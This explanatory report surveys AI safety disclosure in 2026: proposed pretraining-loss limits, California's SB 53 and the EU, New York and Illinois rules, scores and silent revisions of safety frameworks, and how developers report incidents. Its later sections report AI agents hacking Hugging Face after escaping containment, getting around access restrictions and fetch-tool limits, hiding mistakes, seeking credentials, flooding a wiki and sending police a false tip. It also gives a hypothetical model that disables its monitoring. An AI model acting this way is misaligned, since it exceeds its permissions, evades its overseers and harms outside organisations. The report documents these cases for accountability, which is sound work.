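On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by a single number, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) summarises how this would work. Each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

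### How pretraining loss works

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the tokens that actually come next have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, in this case 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens. The loss is also called "log-perplexity".

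OpenAI measured its models' loss on text from its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76, and would be about 50% at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

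In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for its released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall of 0.06, roughly the distance from 0.76 to 0.70, would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A developer that had set a limit in 2025 by extending the old trend would have reached it far sooner than planned.

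Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. The researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used little test text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

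### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. It runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. Setting a common limit would require a common test text, which someone would have to keep out of every developer's training data.

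Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argues that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn from rewards to write code, solve problems and behave as assistants.

The figures for OpenAI's models support the first objection. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post, gives these losses along with scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

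| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

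A developer near a limit could game it by holding back some of its text for a later stage of training that the measure doesn't cover. A model trained with reinforcement learning may also find ways to earn rewards that its developer didn't intend. A limit that shifted effort toward reinforcement learning could therefore slow one kind of progress and make the resulting models harder to trust.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open-weight models that had the same loss but were released at different times. At the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval, 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading developers, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would carry over directly, because developers facing a limit would put more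 effort into whatever it didn't cover.

These arguments weigh against making loss the only limit, which is more than Pachocki proposed, but they are much weaker as arguments against publishing it. Loss reveals progress that a developer may not yet have turned into products, and OpenAI's figures showed a striking sign of acceleration in 2026. Pachocki acknowledges the drawback that publishing loss gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but Anthropic still followed within two weeks. However, loss measures capability, and two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how often they cause harm.

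### One common form or a report for each reader

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that companies should start by considering who will read their reports. No single report can serve everyone, because investors decide where to put money, governments make and enforce rules, civil society groups campaign for people a company may affect, and researchers plan safety work. A loss curve, for example, is useful to a researcher but almost meaningless to someone choosing a chatbot for a school.

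Wallace and Allison-Hope borrow the idea of materiality from financial reporting to choose what goes into each report. Information is material if leaving it out or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. They think an AI system's benchmark scores may be useful to researchers and customers but would mean little to investors or policymakers, who need to know where the serious risks are and who is responsible for them. Both have an interest in this approach, because Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope has it as a client.

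Their argument explains why a 200-page system card can leave a buyer's question unanswered. A company that chooses whom it writes for also chooses which questions to answer. The largest companies already decide for themselves what to tell investors about AI, and Saeri and colleagues found that few of them mention overreliance. Some may have judged correctly that it did not matter to their business, but it may still matter a great deal to their customers. A form with a question about it would at least have made the omission visible.

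A shared template meant to cover everyone, like the Hiroshima framework, has to use general questions, which companies can answer in general terms. A template as detailed as STREAM works for only one kind of test. Two companies can also fill in the same field with numbers that aren't comparable, as the loss curves show.

The two sides partly agree, since Allison-Hope and Wallace also want standard topics and formats, consistent methods and a regular schedule, so that readers can compare companies over time. Evaluation Cards show one way to combine this consistency with reporting for different audiences, by presenting a single underlying record to researchers and policymakers in different forms. Because the company answers the questions only once, it can't give each audience different facts. A single record is easier to use for test scores than for judgements such as why a risk is acceptable,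 but it seems a better starting point than separate reports whose contents each company chooses.

Most of the templates offer little to people who use AI systems, and their coverage of interaction safeguards reflects this. STREAM covers which safeguards were active during a test, but only to help experts interpret the score. Charnock and colleagues ask about human approval and unsupervised running time, but the people involved are the developer's own staff. The G7 code behind the Hiroshima framework encourages organisations to tell users when they are dealing with an AI. None of the four research templates covers whether a customer can stop an agent halfway through a task, how often people catch a mistake at an approval step, or whether a referral to a crisis line appears when someone needs it. A company could complete every field of STREAM for the model inside a companion app without mentioning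 any of these.

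## Laws that require safety disclosure

The EU and three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose some safety information. As of December 2026, the EU's and California's rules are in force, but similar laws in New York and Illinois do not yet apply.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Next dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027 |
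| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The state's yearly reports on incidents begin in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed | In force from 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

### Whom California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the vetoed bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says SB 53 takes a "lighter touch", letting companies fill in the requirements as they establish best practices.

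AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

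Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only large developers need a safety framework, and the law's fines apply only to them. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money could therefore skip its release report without facing a fine under the law.

Outsiders may not know which companies the law covers, because it doesn't require developers to publish how much computing power they used. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year and must consider whether outsiders can check if a company is covered.

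Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
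- the model carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

### One model under SB 53

Suppose an invented company, Corvane, had revenue of $2 billion last year and is training a model called Tern. Corvane plans to use 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations in the first training run and 0.3 × 10²⁶ in reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations puts Tern over the threshold.

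| Date | What happens | What Corvane must do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Training begins | Have a published safety framework, and follow it | The public |
| 1 March | Staff start using Tern | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| 1 September | Corvane releases Tern | Publish a transparency report by the same day | The public |
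| 10 October | Corvane discovers that Tern secretly disabled its monitoring, materially raising catastrophic risk | Report the incident by 25 October | The Office of Emergency Services |
| 20 October | Corvane makes a material change to its framework | Publish the new version and a justification by 19 November | The public |

The safety framework must describe how Corvane approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. Corvane chooses the thresholds itself. It must review the framework at least once a year.

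Every frontier developer's transparency report must give basic facts such as the model's release date, its intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. As a large developer, Corvane must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. Had the law applied in 2025, Google's three-week delay in publishing a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have violated it if the model was over the compute threshold.

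The law doesn't say how detailed a summary must be, so Corvane could report that Tern passed its tests without giving the figures readers need to judge that result.

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
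- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The usual deadline is 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Corvane must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The public can't request the incident reports or the summaries about internal use, because both are exempt from the state's public records law. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. Charnock and colleagues proposed that companies publicly answer questions about internal use, but the summaries required by SB 53 go to a few officials and need to cover only catastrophic risk.

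Corvane may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The statute doesn't set up a routine check on whether the redactions were justified.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its own framework. This lets the state act against some safety-washing, but a company has a defence if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. The ban also doesn't cover claims about everyday harms, such as bad medical advice.

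Employees may know what a company has left out of its disclosures. Frontier developers must not retaliate against covered staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the disclosure rules. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A salesperson at Corvane who found a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

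Opinions differ on how good California's whistleblower protections are. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The forum writer Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, considers the protections relatively good and improving them a low priority.

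A large developer that breaks the disclosure rules, or its own framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For Corvane, $1 million is 0.05% of a year's revenue. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally ignore laws on disclosing training data, since the penalty is smaller than the copyright or privacy liability that disclosure could bring. A company might withhold a safety result for the same reason if the result would help injured customers sue.

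### The same model in the EU

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. Corvane would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that Tern would reach the EU threshold.

Corvane could then show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

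The Act and the Code send different information to three groups.

| Recipient | Under the Act | Added by the Code |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the content used for training | Summaries of the safety framework and of the report on the model, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission | Technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents | The full safety framework, and a full report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time of release |
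| Firms building on the model | Documentation of its capabilities, limitations and technical requirements | Further information on request, normally within 14 days |

In California, the public can read a company's whole framework except for redactions, while in the EU a regulator gets the full version and the public may get only a summary. This difference matters less for a company covered by both laws, because Europeans can read the Californian version online.

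The EU rules give companies that build on a model more information than SB 53 does. Larkfield, the fictional maker of the travel agent Waypoint, could use the documentation of Tern's limits to decide which actions Waypoint should take without approval. Under SB 53, Larkfield would get only what Corvane publishes.

EU reporting also starts at a lower level of harm, since a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt. Signatories to the Code have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as to someone's health.

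Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. They must deliver each update to the AI Office within five business days, along with a log of how and why the framework changed (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Corvane the maximum would be about $60 million, or 60 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, while SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services neither power.

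### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law closely follows SB 53 in many respects. For example, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state now uses revenue instead of computing power to decide which frontier developers are large.

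The biggest difference may be who sets the detailed requirements. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might, for instance, be able to specify what a safety summary must contain without a new law. Developers will also have to file disclosures with the state, as the law firm Davis Polk notes.

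Illinois's law is the first of the three to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also strengthens internal whistleblowing and stops local governments from regulating AI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The auditors will check each company against its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). They could catch a company that promised to test whether its models could help with biological weapons and didn't, but it would be much harder to catch one that promised only to consider such tests "where appropriate".

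California passed two laws on auditing in September 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). One lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise and independence, and the other requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, because advanced models will be in use in all three states, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both are partly right, since a company can probably write one safety framework for all three states but will need an auditor for Illinois from 2028.

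### Federal challenges and enforcement

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Moses writes that a Justice Department task force on AI litigation has targeted California's laws, among others. Only Congress or a court, not an executive order, can overturn a state law, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

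Under SB 53, California can let developers meet a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of its own, but only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. In October 2026, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out. A voluntary scheme like this would have to match California's deadlines and definitions closely to qualify.

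The federal government is challenging state laws while also investigating AI companies under older laws. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had confirmed subpoenaing the two companies. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

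The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. That power has no compute threshold and isn't limited to catastrophes, so the FTC can compare what a company tells customers about almost any safeguard with the company's internal records. Outsiders rarely see such records. The inquiry doesn't mean that either company broke the law.

California has gone further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September 2026 over incidents involving the company's models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued the company in November, and his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards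 and monitoring.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance law long predates AI regulation, and the state can make that argument whether or not an incident reached SB 53's thresholds. If the case goes ahead, the court may see internal safety records that no disclosure law would have made public.

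It is harder to tell whether companies are obeying SB 53 itself. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local. Anyone can see whether a company has put its framework online, but confirming that the company follows it requires access to the company.

### How the safety frameworks score

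*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first released in December 2025, graded the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm commitments more credit than statements about what a company "may" do.

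Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI scored 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The table shows the median score in each area and the score a company would get if it copied the best existing framework on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
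| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

A company could score three times the median by adopting only commitments that other companies have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow established practices from other industries. Even a company that adopted all of these commitments would score low on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI.

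The most common weakness was the lack of a process for finding new kinds of risk. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on having one, and the others scored at most 10%. All 12 scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe". The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

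Several frameworks also tie a company's safeguards to what its competitors do. If one company lowers its standards, others could then justify lowering theirs.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and companies new to a field may reasonably score below an industry with decades of practice. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. More importantly, the scores measure companies' commitments, not whether they keep them. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing test results.

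### Whether the law has changed the frameworks

Some changes are clearly responses to the law. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In it, Anthropic promises a justification within 30 days of any material update, in almost the same words as the statute. The framework is now in its fourth version, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check its list of changes against the old texts.

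Zhu looked for broader effects by tracing 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks. The developers loosened 230 commitments by weakening them, removing them or moving them to a less binding place, and strengthened 76. They also added 173, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision. The frameworks may therefore cover more than before, even though most changes to existing commitments loosened them.

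Zhu's strict definition counts a change as "silent" if the company's own account of the revision doesn't say which commitment changed and in which direction. By this measure, 64% of material changes were silent, though in about half of those cases the account mentioned the general type of commitment that had changed. Changes that weakened a commitment were silent more often (70%) than changes that strengthened one (52%).

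One of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to describe a model that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The newer version refers only to "historical rates". DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, although the old wording was easier to test.

The share of silent changes was 60% in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Among changes to existing commitments, the share that weakened them fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. With so few revisions, these differences don't show that the law had an effect in either direction.

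Zhu's figures also depend on judgements about what counts as material. Language models made by Anthropic did much of the coding, and no other person independently repeated it. When different models recoded a sample, their results differed mostly on whether a change was fully or only partly announced. These differences affect the 64% figure more than the direction of the changes.

SB 53 requires a company to say why it changed its framework but not to list what it changed, so readers may learn little about the changes from its justification. When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, it published a long explanation of why it was giving up its promise to pause development unilaterally. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that revision and found that 58 were unannounced. Of the 86, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

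xAI published no account that Zhu could find of any of its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, contained 44 material changes. SB 53 seems to require a justification for a revision of that size, though the statute doesn't define "material modification" and Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. This would take little work, because developers already know what they changed and a marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Anthropic publishes such copies for most of its revisions, but it did not publish one for this revision, its largest.

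### "Trust but verify" and the missing standard

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from the 2025 California report. Bommasani and colleagues wanted policy to protect the public without blocking innovation, and they looked at the history of other industries. Tobacco companies, for example, had evidence of harm that the public and lawmakers lacked. Requiring AI developers to disclose what they know early on can give lawmakers better evidence for later rules.

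*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, presents the same argument as an answer to a dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but those that wait leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify what the companies say.

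SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers' reports than on verifying them. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but the statute gives it no power to inspect the tests behind them. The attorney general can investigate, but usually needs a reason to suspect wrongdoing first.

Singer and colleagues accept that California should do more after SB 53. They say the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents, and that it needs to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some choices are still open, including how detailed frameworks must be and which companies the law should cover. Contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that will make some of these choices.

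Critics object that disclosure requirements don't set a safety standard. According to Moses, no current California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Corvane could find that Tern gives expert-level help with biological weapons, say so in its transparency report and still release it, as long as its framework allows the release. SB 53 would punish Corvane for hiding the result but not for releasing Tern.

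The law may even discourage strict promises, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. A promise to "consider" a safeguard adds almost no legal risk, so companies would tend to use the vague language that SaferAI marked down.

Supporters of disclosure reply that nobody yet knows what the standard should be. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The dispute over limits on pretraining loss shows how hard it is to choose a measure. But lawmakers can require a few basic precautions, such as independent testing before release, without a perfect measure of risk.

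The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce those risks as well as report them. Signatories to its Code of Practice also promise not to release a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can step in if it disagrees.

California may follow. An executive order of September 2026 told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting, according to Moses. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and to AI agents getting past companies' security measures. The state announced its next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), but new duties for developers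 would generally need new legislation.

OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

### How far the laws reach agents and their users

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, so it covers OpenAI because it made the model inside its agent. It doesn't cover a company like Larkfield, which buys access to someone else's model. Larkfield decides which tools Waypoint has and when Waypoint must ask for approval, but SB 53 doesn't require Larkfield to disclose any of this.

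Even a large developer may not have to report a hack by its own agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its internal tests had escaped containment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under the statute, a hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage must be reported only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

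SB 53 barely covers interaction safeguards. A transparency report must include the model's intended uses and restrictions, but it doesn't have to describe stop buttons, approval steps or crisis referrals. Emotional dependence doesn't meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, however many people it affects, because it develops over months and isn't one of the three listed kinds of conduct. California and New York address some of these harms in separate laws on companion chatbots.

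The EU AI Act regulates products as well as models. Makers of AI products that interact with people must design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must also assess systemic risks, including harmful manipulation.

The Act's strongest rules on human control apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. The high-risk list doesn't cover an AI travel agent or an ordinary companion app. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

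Consumer protection law may therefore matter more for many agents than any of the new disclosure laws. If Larkfield advertises that Waypoint always asks before spending money, and Waypoint doesn't, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, but it would have no claim to check if Larkfield said nothing about approval.

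## How developers report incidents after release

California officials decided that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, although OpenAI calls it its most severe incident of that kind. Developers have therefore largely decided for themselves what to disclose about milder incidents, when, and to whom. Many of the incidents disclosed in 2026 happened during tests or internal use, but the models reached other people's real systems, and some of the models were already on sale.

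An incident usually has to get through five steps before the public learns about it.

| Step | What the developer does | Where delay or loss enters |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds the event in its records, or hears about it from an outsider | Nobody searches the right records, or the search misses the event |
| Triage | Decides whether the event counts as an incident, and how serious it is | The event fits no category, or staff judge it too minor |
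| Telling those affected | Contacts the organisation or people involved | The developer waits until it has finished investigating, or writes to the wrong address |
| Telling authorities | Files a report or briefs officials | The event falls below the legal threshold |
| Public report | Publishes an account | The developer leaves out names and details |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers similar ground under the headings of detection and triage, investigation and response, and external reporting.

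### Finding an incident

A developer's models produce far more transcripts, the records of their work, than its staff can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts, and Anthropic reported three cases on 30 July. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January.

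Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as severe. The fourth case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only because it was preparing evidence for someone else.

Even the wider search did not uncover every incident. Anthropic published its results on 9 September, and 19 days later it found that a model had sent police a false tip in July. Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than the four hacking cases, so the search may have passed over it as minor.

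Outsiders sometimes publicise an incident before the developer does. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers published their report on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

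### OpenAI's process for deciding what to publish

OpenAI said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had signed one, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the code's duties cover events such as serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, and a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of its categories.

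OpenAI announced its own process on 16 September. As Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe it, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

- cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days
- cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days
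- cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving third parties, which will take longer

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. If employees think a case should be public and are overruled, they can appeal to senior leaders. The company says it favours transparency in this process even when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

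The weakness of this process is that harm to outsiders is most likely to fall under the slowest track, which has no fixed number of days. The two targets are also for publication, so they don't specify how soon OpenAI will contact an affected organisation. They also can't shorten the time it takes an employee to notice and flag a case.

OpenAI published six cases along with the process. Its models had, among other things, hidden mistakes, looked for credentials they had not been given, and put files on public websites. The earliest case happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

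### What Anthropic disclosed on 9 October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is one of the standalone reports that the company now publishes between its system cards and risk reports. It describes four kinds of conduct by Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
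- working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic told each agency involved and briefed the White House. It said the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it was withholding the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

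Two of the agencies soon became known anyway. Philadelphia's police department issued its own statement about the false tip. A State Department official said a model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them and learned of them from Anthropic on 8 October.

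These details help readers judge the claim of minimal impact. "A sensitive form on a real website" could be a form for complaining about a pothole or for sending a tip about a murder. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the location of a software flaw that others could exploit, but that reason is weaker for a form that anyone can fill in. The organisations' requests for anonymity are harder to ignore.

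On the day of Anthropic's report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models." According to Curi and colleagues, the task force did not make clear how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. It also did not define "incident", so a company could still decide that a case like the wiki posts did not count.

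### The Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip

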